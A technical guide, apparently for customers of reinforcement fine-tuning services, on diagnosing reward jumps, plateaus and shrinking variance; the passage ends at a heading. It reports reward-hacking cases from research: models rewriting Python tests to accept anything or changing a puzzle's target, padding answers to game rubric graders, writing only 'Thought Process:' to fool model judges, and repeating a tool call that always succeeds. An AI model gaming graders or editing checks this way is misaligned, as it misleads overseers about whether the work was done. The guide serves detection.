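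On 500 science questions, a program that read only boxed answers measured a gain of 30.6 points for one pair of models, while the more tolerant program measured a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three benchmarks, 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. The figure was 77% when Lyu replaced the tolerant program with language models that read a sample of the responses in full, and it was still 79% with a prompt that asked for a boxed answer.

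Format does not always play such a large part. A 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe showed almost no format gain, because its base model already used the box when asked. On the mathematics benchmarks with open answers, both models in each pair boxed nearly all their answers, so there was almost no format gain even when a program read only the box. Lyu compared finished models and did not track the reward during training, but the method is easy to apply to a reward jump. A customer with logged answers from before and after the jump can score both sets with a second, more tolerant extractor, without a new training run.

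A format gain can still be useful, for example when the customer's software needs valid JSON, but it is weak evidence that the content of the answers has improved. Where format has its own sub-score, that sub-score can rise while accuracy stays flat.

### A limit that no longer binds

Answers can also fail because they hit the token limit. Verma trained a model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The first run allowed 256 tokens per answer, which cut off every answer. In a separate run with 1,024 tokens, only about 3% were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of roughly 3. A customer who pauses a job, raises the limit and resumes would see a similar jump within one reward curve.

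In a resumed run, Verma raised the cap for a search agent, a model that looks things up before it answers, to four turns per question. The agent had done badly on multi-hop questions, which need one search to find a fact and another to build on it. After the change, its accuracy on these questions rose by about 15 points. Verma concludes that the agent already knew how to answer them and had been running out of turns. That is probably the main reason, although the agent also kept training under the new cap and may have learned to use the extra turns better.

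If a higher limit caused the jump, the gain should start at the step where the limit changed and appear mostly on tasks that need the extra room. Reward on questions that one search can answer should hardly change. The share of answers that end exactly at the limit should drop at the same time. Reward can also jump this way without a change to the settings if the model learns to work more briefly and its answers start to fit within the limit.

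OpenAI's published record of one training step may contain answers of this kind. The job had a single grader, which gave an average of 0.447 to the 501 answers it scored, yet the overall training reward was 0.422. The average token count in the record implies 510 answers. The two rewards agree exactly if the nine missing answers counted as −1 each:

(501 × 0.4471 − 9) / 510 = 0.4216

Perhaps those nine never finished. Every error count in the record is zero, so the only sign of them is the gap between the overall reward and the grader's average. If a tenth of the answers dropped out this way and later started reaching the grader, with the same average score as the rest, the overall reward would rise from 0.30 to 0.45.

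### A change in the measurement

The changing mix of prompts can also produce what looks like a jump in training reward. Take a model that succeeds on 80% of its attempts at easy prompts and 20% at hard ones, and a dataset with equal numbers of both. A batch of 24 prompts with 10 easy and 14 hard ones has an expected reward of

(10 × 0.8 + 14 × 0.2) / 24 = 0.45

The next batch happens to have 16 easy prompts and 8 hard ones:

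(16 × 0.8 + 8 × 0.2) / 24 = 0.60

The validation set keeps its even mix, so its expected reward is 0.50 both times.

With random batches of this size, about one step in 13 has 16 or more easy prompts. A single-step spike is therefore unremarkable, but a rise that lasts for dozens of steps needs another explanation. One possibility is that the data file is sorted by topic or difficulty, which can keep the training reward high for as long as the easy stretch lasts. If the job passes through the data more than once and the logs record the reward for each prompt, the customer can compare rewards for the same prompts on the first and second pass.

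Grader failures can produce the same two numbers. Suppose the answers would average 0.60 if graded correctly, but a quarter of the grader's calls fail and count as zero. The curve shows 0.45 until the fault ends and 0.60 afterwards. This time the validation reward jumps as well if the fault affected both training and validation prompts. OpenAI reports separate error rates for outages in its own Python system, crashes in the customer's code and failed calls to a judging model, and the relevant rate should fall when the reward rises. A Bedrock customer who repairs the grading function during a run should note the step at which the new version took over.

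Verma describes a fault that raised no error. A Qwen3 model spent its whole budget of 512 tokens on reasoning and never reached its final answer, so the scoring program took a number from the middle of the working, which made the model look broken. Verma then allowed longer answers, turned off the reasoning mode for this test and accepted only boxed answers. The trained model now scored 90.5%, but the untrained one scored 89.5% under the same conditions, a difference well within the noise on 200 questions. Without the untrained model's score, the improvement would have looked like a result of training. Any change to a grader can be checked in the same way, by scoring an old checkpoint with the new version.

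Pausing and resuming a job can shift the score slightly on its own. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) compared a downloaded 1.5-billion-parameter model with the initial checkpoint saved by the training software. The saved copy scored 39.6% on one mathematics benchmark, against 36.0% for the original, and its average over six benchmarks was two points higher. The paper attributes the difference to numerical precision. An effect of that size might explain a small step after a restart, but it is unlikely to explain a jump of 15 points. More likely, someone changed a setting during the pause.

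### Narrowing down the cause

A reward jump alone means only that the average grader score went up. The answers may not have improved, and the model may not even have changed. Four details help narrow the causes.

| Cause | Duration | Validation reward | Parse errors | Spread across prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New skill | lasting rise, often after a long flat stretch | rises | little change | easier prompts first |
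| Format learned | lasting rise, often early | rises | fall, if the service counts them | prompts the model could already solve |
| Limit lifted | starts at the change | rises if the same limit applied | may fall | long or multi-step tasks |
| Easier batch | one step, or as long as the easy stretch lasts | flat | little change | no gain on repeated prompts |
| Grader repaired | starts at the repair | rises if the fault affected it | may fall, as may other grading errors | prompts affected by the fault |
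| Exploit | lasting rise after a slow start | usually rises | little change | wherever the flaw applies |

Validation reward is the quickest check for an easier batch, if it is measured precisely enough. With 20 graded answers, a true rise of 0.15 could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI accepts up to 1,000 validation examples, and using all of them lowers the standard error to 0.016 or less. With that many examples, a flat validation curve is good evidence that a rise in training reward came from the batch, or at least from something confined to the training prompts.

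Validation accuracy can also rise strongly while the training score barely changes, as happened when Verma rewrote the search tool's description and resumed training. In a separate test without training, the best wording added only about one point on average, so the new description alone probably doesn't account for the whole rise.

The customer can then identify most format gains, lifted limits and grader repairs from error rates and a record of changed settings. A new skill and an exploit are much harder to tell apart, because they can look identical in the first three columns. The spread across prompts helps somewhat if the customer sorts the prompts into levels by how often the untrained model solves them and plots each level separately. With 20 validation prompts and four levels, each level has only five prompts, which is too few to show the order in which the levels rise. With 1,000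 prompts, each level has 250 and a standard error of about 0.03.

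## Reward levelling off near the grader's maximum

When a reward curve flattens close to 1, nearly every answer is getting full marks. The model may have mastered the task, or it may have found a way to pass the grader every time. The curve looks the same in both cases, and more training is unlikely to separate them, because the answers within most groups now get the same reward. The height of the plateau can still help tell them apart. Few graders accept every right answer, so even a perfect model should usually score a little below the maximum, and a customer can estimate how far below.

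### The highest honest score

Suppose a pass/fail grader accepts a share *a* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. If a share *c* of the model's answers is right, then

mean reward = *c*·*a* + (1 − *c*)·*f*

With *a* = 0.92 and *f* = 0.05, a model that is always wrong earns an average reward of 0.05, one that is right half the time earns 0.485, and a perfect one earns 0.92. As long as both rates stay fixed and *a* is larger than *f*, no mix of right and wrong answers can average more than *a*, so 0.92 is the honest ceiling. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula, written in terms of the share of wrong answers, to model GRPO with a faulty grader.

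Solving for *c* turns a reward into an estimate of accuracy:

*c* = (mean reward − *f*) / (*a* − *f*)

A mean reward of 0.70 implies that about 75% of the answers are right, but 0.98 would imply 107%. That is impossible, so *a* or *f* must have changed since the customer measured them.

Real ceilings can be much lower than 0.92. The rates below come from *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders.

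| Grader | *a* (honest ceiling) | *f* | Reward if half of the answers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, mathematics problems | 0.896 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Language model as checker, same problems | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.59 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 0.608 | 0.020 | 0.31 |

Subject matters too. Rule-based checkers accept 86–93% of right answers on average in mathematics, but only 35–58% on general science questions.

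The ceiling can also shift as the model improves, because graders make more mistakes on some prompts than on others. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model checking answers without a reference rejected 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems and 49% of those to the hardest quarter. A customer who measured *a* while the model being trained could solve only the easiest quarter would get 0.994. Once that model could solve both quarters, the ceiling across them would be about 0.75. The sample used to estimate *a* therefore needs correct answers to hard prompts, even if an expert has to write them.

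### Why reward can rise above the ceiling

The harmless explanation is that the model has learned to write correct answers in a form the grader accepts, for example "1/2" instead of "0.5", which raises *a* and the ceiling with it. The other is that the model has found wrong answers the grader accepts, which raises *f*.

If only *f* had changed, a plateau at 0.98 would be alarming. Even a grader that accepted every wrong answer would give

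0.92*c* + (1 − *c*) = 0.98

which means *c* = 0.25, so at least three quarters of the answers would be wrong. In practice an exploit often raises *a* as well, since a phrase that makes the grader accept anything also rescues right answers that it used to reject. If both rates reach 0.98, the reward is 0.98 whatever the share of right answers. A customer who finds that *a* has risen still has to check *f*.

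Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately produced both a delay and a plateau. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added flaws to an otherwise exact checker. One version rejected right answers that contained a common mathematical notation. The model stopped using the notation and reached about the same accuracy as with the exact checker, but later. Another version accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, and true accuracy levelled off below that of the run with the exact checker.

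Gupta and Joshi also tried checkers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. True accuracy was 85.6% with the exact checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and 0.6% when it was "python". The model could open a normal solution with "Certainly!", but "python" led it to write code-like text and then make up a number. Either word earned full marks regardless of the answer, so a high reward couldn't distinguish the model that still solved most of the sums from the one that solved almost none.

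### Estimating both rates

A customer can estimate *a* and *f* by drawing logged answers at random, having experts mark each one right or wrong without seeing its grade, and counting how many right answers and how many wrong answers the grader accepted. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. Here is an invented example with 200 labelled answers per sample.

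| Sample | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 92 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.485 |
| End, if the model learned the phrasing | 196 of 200 | none to grade | 0.98 |
| End, if the model exploits the grader | 108 of 110 | 88 of 90 | 0.98 |

In both end samples *a* is 0.98, and the samples differ only in their wrong answers. If too few wrong answers remain to estimate *f*, then *f* hardly affects the reward anyway.

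Small samples limit the test. If the grader accepts 92 of 100 right answers, the standard error of *a* is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 100), or about 0.027, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.85 to 0.96. That range excludes a plateau at 0.98 but not one at 0.95. If the untrained model is right only 30% of the time, experts have to label more than 330 answers to find 100 right ones.

The height of the plateau is also uncertain. When *a* is 0.92, a grader has a 19% chance (0.92^20) of accepting 20 right answers in a row, so a perfect score on a 20-answer validation set is weak evidence that *a* is higher. With 100 right answers and the same *a*, the chance that at least 98 pass is only about 1%.

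These figures assume independent answers, so the sample should contain one answer per prompt. One study in the survey found a correlation of 0.53 between grading failures within groups of eight answers. At that correlation, eight answers to one prompt provide about as much information as 1.7 answers to different prompts.

The labels can also be wrong, especially if the customer replaces the experts with a stricter automatic grader. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small Qwen coding model on 250 programming tasks, using either the roughly three tests that came with each task or about a hundred extra ones. An audit of the 2,821 answers that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones found that only about 48% were wrong. Using the extra tests as labels would therefore have roughly doubled the estimate of *f*.

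Zhang's experiment also shows why the sample from the start of training matters. The weak tests added 8.37 points to the training reward, but the share of undeserved passes was at its long-run level from the first steps. On held-out tasks, the model trained on the weak tests finished only 0.2 points behind the other model. A high *f* at the end of a run may mean the grader was lenient all along, and only a rise in *f* suggests the model has learned to exploit it.

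### Near-perfect reward with almost no true success

The honest ceiling doesn't help when the grader accepts practically every right answer, because *a* is then close to 1 and no plateau can exceed it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents an environment of this kind, built from the Countdown number puzzle. The model receives two short Python files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the solution, the other with the test that checks it, and returns edited versions of both. It earns reward when the test passes. The researchers separately check the solution against the original puzzle, but they don't use this true score in training.

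Of eight models trained with GRPO, six got better at the puzzle without learning to cheat. The other two learned to cheat, and their true success rate stopped rising at about the time the cheating began. One of these two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, cheated in about 60% of its answers after training. In one case, it had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10, but it found an expression that came to 175 and changed the target in the file to match.

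In a second experiment, the models first learned from about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini. The researchers had kept only solutions that passed the test, but about 1.2% of those cheated. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had not learned to cheat before, cheated in 96.3% of its answers, almost always by rewriting the test to accept anything. With more random sampling, it cheated in 85.0%. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions from the data and repeated the training, the model hardly ever cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles.

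A customer comparing the two runs by reward would have chosen the cheating model, which passed the test at least 85% of the time but solved at most 15% of the puzzles, and at most 3.7% under the less random setting. The honest model levelled off at a lower reward because it could not solve every puzzle. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) used a different set of demonstrations, 10% of which cheated, and training on the test result alone again led quickly to cheating.

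Model judges can fail just as badly. In a case that Gupta and Joshi cite, the judge over-rewarded stock phrases for opening a line of reasoning, and 94% of the trained model's outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:".

### Exploits that level off lower

When an exploit earns only partial credit, reward can level off well below the grader's maximum. OpenAI's *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) documents such an exploit in a walkthrough for o4-mini. The model had to answer short medical cases with a single phrase each, such as a diagnosis or a treatment. OpenAI used 100 training and 100 test questions and tried three graders in turn.

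The original grader gave 85% of the weight to word overlap with the reference and 15% to an exact match. The overlap measure ignores extra words, so when the reference was "acute rheumatic fever", an answer that gave those words followed by a long explanation of the cause scored 0.85. If a model padded every answer until it included the reference's words, its reward would level off at 0.85. The reward in this run hardly moved, so it didn't reach that level.

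OpenAI then had GPT-4.1 apply a rubric that added up points:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.15 |
| Clinical synonym | 0.35 |
| Same disease family | 0.35 |
| Some shared words | 0.15 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 |

Scores rose, sometimes by 20 to 30 points, but the answers were no more clinically accurate. The model had begun to pad its single-phrase answers with synonyms, doses and whole treatment plans. When the reference was "aspirin", it might recommend chewable aspirin at a stated dose plus nitroglycerin. Read literally, the rubric gives such an answer every point except those for an exact match, or 0.85, compared with only 0.70 for a short, correct synonym that shares no words with the reference. The reward in a run that relied entirely on padding would therefore level off 15 points below the maximum.

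The final grader gave 90% of the weight to clinical similarity, on a six-level scale, and 10% to spelling. OpenAI also added contrasting examples, some based on the padded answers. In the grader's examples, "valproic acid" scores 0.982 against the reference "valproate", although the two count as the same answer. A correct synonym with no similarity in spelling would get 0.90, so the reward ceiling for honest answers is again below 1.

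On the test questions, the fine-tuned model averaged 0.72 over three runs, compared with 0.67 for the original o4-mini and 0.68 for the larger o3. Each of its runs beat all three of o4-mini's, but the test used the same grader as the training, so the gain isn't independent evidence of better medical answers. A chart that OpenAI attributes to the final grader seems to show scores from the old string grader instead, because the individual scores listed with it have far more than the three decimal places used by the final grader. On that chart, 39 of the fine-tuned model's answers fall in the top two of ten bands, compared with 46 for the original. String matching undervalues correct synonyms, so the lower count doesn't prove that the model got worse. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the wordiness had returned.

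### Honest plateaus

Reward can level off without grader exploitation, most simply because the data is easy. Verma regards a run that climbs and then flattens at a sensible accuracy as a success. Prompts can also become easy during training. In one experiment from *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026), the model had mastered another 443 prompts by step 80, while its accuracy on the AIME 2025 math competition rose from 22% to 33%. The method turned mastered prompts into new training material, so accuracy might have risen less in an ordinary run.

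Memorising the training prompts produces a less useful plateau, where the training reward is near 1 but the validation reward lags behind. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* by training models on only eight mathematics problems. They defined saturation as the first step at which the training reward reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. The table shows gains in percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems outside the training data.

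| Model | Saturation step | Gain up to saturation | Largest further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |

(The largest later gain can't be negative by the paper's own definition, so the last figure presumably means that there was none.)

Llama reached the plateau first, and what it learned carried over the least. Many of its correct answers also came with reasoning that did not support them. A quick climb to the maximum reward on a small dataset is therefore reason to suspect memorisation, although results from the two Qwen models show that a slower climb doesn't guarantee a larger gain.

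Memorisation can even push the training reward above the honest ceiling. In another experiment, Rahman and colleagues replaced up to 90% of the reference answers with wrong ones. An honest model could then earn only about 0.1, yet Llama's training reward followed nearly the same curve as with correct references, because the model learned the wrong answers. In the formula, *f* had risen on the training prompts. The grader scored answers correctly against its references, so the remedy is to correct the data.

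Test accuracy sometimes keeps rising after the training reward has saturated. Yiping Wang and colleagues found this in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, where they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem. Training accuracy approached 100% before step 100, but average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a different training problem, it rose 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. The model eventually filled its answers to the training problem with multilingual gibberish around the correct calculation, but its test answers remained readable.

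Some training signal remains on such a plateau because the model still fails occasionally. Each step used 128 groups, each containing eight answers to one problem. At 99% accuracy, about 8% of those groups would contain at least one failure, leaving roughly ten groups per step to learn from.

One of the training problems also had an imprecise reference answer, 12.8, for a wind speed equal to the cube root of 2,048, which is about 12.70. Before training, the model answered 12.7 or 12.70 in 58% of its attempts and 12.8 in 6%. To get full marks it had to learn the less accurate answer, but its general mathematics still improved. Reward can therefore level off above what accurate answers would earn while the model gets better at other problems.

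But such late gains are usually small. Wang and colleagues did not see them when training on 1,209 problems. Training accuracy had still not saturated after 2,000 steps, and test accuracy barely improved after step 1,000. Across the models and subjects that Rahman and colleagues report in detail, the largest further gain was 7.1 points, for a Llama model trained on graph puzzles. Taking the best of many later scores also makes a gain look larger than it is.

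The Qwen results need particular caution. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 55% of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, which suggests that it had seen them before. They also report that even random rewards raised its score by 21 points. Rising accuracy on an old public benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reward plateau reflects real improvement rather than grader exploitation, and accuracy on a customer's own unpublished test questions is safer evidence.

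### Plateaus as poor learning

AWS's monitoring page for SageMaker gives plateaus a third meaning, poor learning, and lists them among concerning patterns. But it also gives a reward that no longer improves as a reason to stop training. Both can be right, depending on how high the reward is when it levels off. For rewards stuck at a low level, AWS suggests testing the grader on known good and bad answers, measuring the untrained model's performance, adding more varied data and adjusting settings such as the learning rate. If the untrained model almost never succeeds, AWS recommends training on worked examples first.

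OpenAI's string grader produced a plateau of this kind. The untrained o4-mini averaged about 0.58 on the training questions, and the reward stayed flat during training. OpenAI concluded that the grader's signal was not rich enough to learn from. The grader also scored some correct answers far below full marks. For example, it gave "gallstone ileus" only 0.82 because the reference answer spelled "gallstone" as two words.

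A weak grader can keep a model from learning as much as it could. Gupta and Joshi cite a coding experiment in which the best reward was 0.704 with a checking model of 4 billion parameters and 0.871 with one of 30 billion. A customer who saw only the lower plateau might have concluded that the model being trained had reached its limit.

Verma distinguishes stalled runs, where the answers in each group start getting identical rewards early on, from finished runs, where the average reward is near a ceiling but rewards within the groups still vary.

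## Shrinking variance across samples

When a model settles on one way of answering, its samples become more alike, and their rewards usually do too. This happens when a model keeps repeating an exploit, but also in ordinary successful training. "Variance" can refer to several quantities here, and they can change independently.

### Reward variance and answer diversity

Rewards can vary within a group, because some answers to a prompt pass and others fail. They can also vary between prompts, because the model does better on some than on others. Together these make up the total variance of the rewards in a batch:

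total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the prompts' mean rewards

Suppose a pass/fail grader scores answers to two prompts, and the model solves one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The variance within groups is 0.09 and the variance between prompts is 0.16. If the model solved both half the time, they would be 0.25 and 0. The total is 0.25 in both cases, because with pass/fail grading it is always m(1 − m), where m is the mean reward. The total variance of a batch therefore adds no information to the reward curve, but the split between within-group and between-prompt variance does.

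Small groups distort that split. With five answers per prompt, dividing the squared distances by five instead of four makes the within-group variance 20% too low on average, and the missing amount appears as variance between prompts. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each prompt, the averages of five answers would still have a variance of 0.05.

Reward variance does not measure how diverse the answers are. Eight correct explanations in different words can all earn 1, which makes the variance zero, and an inconsistent grader can give different rewards to nearly identical answers. Reflection AI looked for inconsistent grading while training its Beam model by searching groups for identical or very similar code with different grades.

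### Why success shrinks reward variance

If a model passes a prompt with probability p, the reward variance within the prompt's group of answers is p(1 − p). The chance that eight answers in a group all pass or all fail is p^8 + (1 − p)^8.

| Success rate | Within-group variance | Unanimous groups of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.048 | 66% |
| 20% | 0.160 | 17% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 1% |
| 80% | 0.160 | 17% |
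| 95% | 0.048 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.010 | 92% |

A model that honestly reaches a 95% success rate will pass all eight attempts in about two thirds of its groups (0.95^8 is 0.66). As the model learns a prompt it used to fail, the variance first rises and then falls. An exploit that reaches the same pass rate produces the same numbers, so low variance near the top of the reward scale is not evidence of exploitation.

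Variance is less closely tied to the reward level when the grader gives partial credit. If padding earns every answer exactly 0.85, as OpenAI's string grader could have allowed, the variance is zero even though the reward is well below the maximum. That combination is a good reason to read the samples, but it can also occur without exploitation, for example when the grader never awards a component worth 0.15.

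### Zero-variance groups and dynamic sampling

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, and such groups are common. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed the logs of a standard GRPO run on mathematics problems with eight answers per group. Of 16,882 steps, 58.8% had zero reward variance, and the share rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. These figures don't separate groups in which every answer passed from groups in which every answer failed, so the rise could come from problems the model had learned to solve, problems it couldn't solve, or both.

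*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a widely used remedy called dynamic sampling. It samples extra prompts, discards those whose sampled answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. When the researchers added this as the last of five changes to GRPO, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 42 to 50.

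Researchers still build on dynamic sampling. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) gives extra weight to the rare correct answers it finds on hard prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that, with a fixed group size, most groups on hard prompts contain no correct answers, so the filter discards them and training concentrates on prompts of middling difficulty. It instead samples more answers to the harder prompts.

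Dynamic sampling also changes the curves if the logs cover only the groups it keeps. Every group of eight must then contain at least one failure, so the training reward can't exceed 7/8, or 0.875, and the variance within a group can't fall below about 0.11. A model that passes every prompt 95% of the time would have a logged reward of 0.85, and a model that passes 99% of the time would have 0.87. The number of discarded groups is more informative. At a 95% success rate, the software would have to sample about three prompts for each one it keeps, and at 99% it would have to sample about 13.

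### Entropy in ordinary training

Entropy also falls when training goes well. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. They chose problems with checkable answers to avoid reward hacking. Entropy dropped sharply at the start of training and then fell slowly towards zero, while validation accuracy rose quickly and levelled off. On average, 73% of the drop in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

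They found that a simple curve fits the relationship in runs that take no measures to preserve entropy:

R = −a·e^H + b

Here R is validation accuracy, H is entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to the model and data. On this curve, accuracy is highest at zero entropy, where it equals b − a. If entropy starts at 0.6, 87% of the possible gain comes from the fall to 0.1 and the other 13% from the fall from 0.1 to zero.

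Giving a positive advantage to a token that is already likely narrows the model's choices and lowers entropy, while giving one to a rare token does the opposite. In Cui and colleagues' runs, the likelier tokens tended to have higher advantages, which kept lowering entropy. A rare exploit should therefore raise entropy a little as it spreads and lower it once it dominates, as should a rare but valid method.

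Cui and colleagues also removed prompts whose answers were all right or all wrong, so every group used for training contained both passes and failures. Entropy still collapsed, which shows that it can fall without zero-variance groups.

High entropy can be a sign of poor learning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to answer multi-step questions using a Wikipedia search tool. They tried three rewards, with three runs each. One required an exact match with the reference answer, another gave partial credit for overlapping words, and a third added a minimum of 0.1 for well-formed answers.

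Entropy declined in five of the six partial-credit runs but ended near its starting value in two of the three exact-match runs. Exact match also produced the least accurate trained models. Their best checkpoints up to step 180 averaged 27.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 30.5% and 30.7% for the partial-credit rewards and 9.2% for the untrained model. The link between entropy and accuracy is tentative because the difference in entropy appeared within those 180 steps for only one of the three random seeds.

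Jayadas and colleagues suspect that exact match gave the model too little to learn from. At the start, fewer than 5% of training answers matched exactly, so at least 78% of groups of five would have contained no match. They did not log the reward variance within groups, which would have tested this explanation directly.

It also matters which answers disappear as entropy falls. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split the entropy of complete answers into three parts:

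H(answers) = H(pass or fail) + p·H(passing answers) + (1 − p)·H(failing answers)

Suppose a model is equally likely to write any of 32 answers, of which 16 pass and 16 fail. Its entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 bits. If it learns to avoid the failing answers but still writes all 16 passing ones equally often, the entropy falls to 4 bits. If it always writes the same passing answer, the entropy is zero, whether that answer is a correct solution or an exploit.

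Yu and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with six algorithms, using one run for each combination. One algorithm, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training. The models it trained still solved 61% and 71% of MATH-500, up from 49% and 36% before training. But when given 64 attempts at each problem, they solved fewer problems than the untrained models did. Near-zero entropy can therefore accompany real improvement, although it can also reduce the number of problems a model can solve over many attempts.

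In another run, variance disappeared because training broke down. The model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its answers ran into the token limit and stopped giving a boxed result. Nearly every answer failed, so the rewards within each group became identical. The falling reward distinguishes this from a successful exploit.

Training settings can change entropy too. GRPO usually limits how far an update can move a token's probability. With a common limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.9 can rise almost to 1. *DAPO* raises the upper limit to 28% so that the probabilities of rare tokens can rise further. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that, in mathematics training, the upper limit reduces entropy and the lower limit increases it. If entropy changes after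 a host updates its training software, the update may be the cause rather than the grader.

### Collapses onto an exploit

*Learning to Present* (Kumar and Arunachalam, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model that was trained to make slide presentations with 14 software tools but settled on a single useless action. One of the tools, `review_deck`, reports on the slides without changing them and always succeeds. Calls to the other tools can fail and incur a penalty.

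Training reward kept rising as the model got worse. The model saved at step 200 completed 95.8% of 48 test assignments, while the one saved at step 1,000 called `review_deck` on all 35 turns and made no slides. It received a bonus of 0.01 per call, or 0.35 in total.

| Steps | Average reward | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–49 | −0.953 | −1.188 | −0.750 |
| 150–199 | −0.655 | −1.063 | −0.250 |
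| 250–299 | −0.375 | −0.750 | −0.063 |
| 350–399 | −0.125 | −0.375 | 0.000 |
| 500 onwards | −0.08 to −0.13 | −0.375 | 0.000 |

The range was widest around the best checkpoint and later shrank by more than half, but it probably doesn't measure variance within groups. All the lowest and highest values are multiples of 1/16 after rounding, which suggests they are averages over 16 answers at a single step. The highest value of exactly zero suggests the small bonus mattered less during training than the chance to avoid penalties.

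Kumar and Arunachalam first interpreted the high variance at step 300 as healthy diversity. When they tested that checkpoint, it made two useful calls and then spent the other 33 turns reviewing the unfinished presentation. They concluded that the variance came from behaviour left over from the untrained model. A customer who waits for variance to shrink may therefore notice such an exploit too late.

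The run had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and each group had only two answers. Both settings probably made the collapse more likely. In a group of two, GRPO gives the higher-scoring answer an advantage of +1 and the other −1, however small the difference in reward. The case doesn't show how often the same reward would cause a collapse under other settings.

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a similar collapse when a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model judged answers against a reference. The model in training learned to write only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge consistently accepted. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, while the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's choices have moved from the starting model's, rose sharply.

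When all the answers are the same, any remaining reward variance must come from the judge. On one set of general questions, this judge accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time. If its verdict on each question never changed, a model that always gave this answer would have zero reward variance within groups and 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.22 between prompts. If the judge instead accepted the answer at random, with the same probability on every question, all of that variance would be within groups.

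A reader would recognise either exploit from a few samples, but similarity alone is weaker evidence. Responses in some groups were also nearly identical in the initial GRPO runs for *DAPO*, which used a program to check mathematics answers. An exploit can also leave samples diverse. A rigged test function accepts any program, so the rest of the code can vary.

### Verma's dashboard thresholds

Verma offers specific warning levels as starting points, based on experience with training runs on one or a few GPUs, but advises customers to measure their own.

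| Measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Entropy per token | slides from about 0.4 towards 0.05; intervene after about 10 steps below 0.10 |
| Standard deviation of reward | approaches zero |
| KL divergence from the starting model | spikes, or exceeds about 0.5 |
| Gradient norm (the size of the proposed update) | spikes; cap it at 1.0 |

In Verma's experience, most failed runs show these signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. But in Cui and colleagues' experiments, entropy also approached zero in successful runs, so a customer who treated the entropy threshold as proof of failure could stop a job that was working. Reading samples is a better response to crossing the threshold than ending the run.

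Verma distinguishes entropy collapse from advantage collapse. Entropy collapse typically occurs between steps 20 and 50, as the model's choices narrow until its answers are identical. The remedies include a higher upper limit on probability changes and a lower learning rate. Advantage collapse typically occurs between steps 30 and 80, when the answers in each group earn the same reward even if their wording differs. For this, Verma recommends dynamic sampling, groups of at least 16 answers, partial credit, or removing prompts that are too easy or too hard.

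Verma uses the share of zero-variance groups to tell the two apart. This doesn't always work, because identical answers normally get identical rewards and so produce zero-variance groups too. Entropy is a useful second check. If many groups have zero variance while entropy remains high, the model's answers still vary and the prompts are probably too easy or too hard for it.

A customer should also count all-right and all-wrong groups separately. Verma almost stopped a 32-billion-parameter run on hard mathematics problems because 70% of the steps showed zero reward and zero loss. Every answer in those groups had failed, but the run was healthy because the model was learning from mixed groups in the other steps. With a pass/fail grader, an all-wrong group can't contain a successful exploit, so only a growing share of all-right groups could suggest one.

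Verma lists different signs of reward hacking by repetition: reward that stays level or rises, increasing KL divergence, nonsensical text and a falling score from a separate judge. The first two can also occur in training without reward hacking.

### Reward on easy and hard prompts

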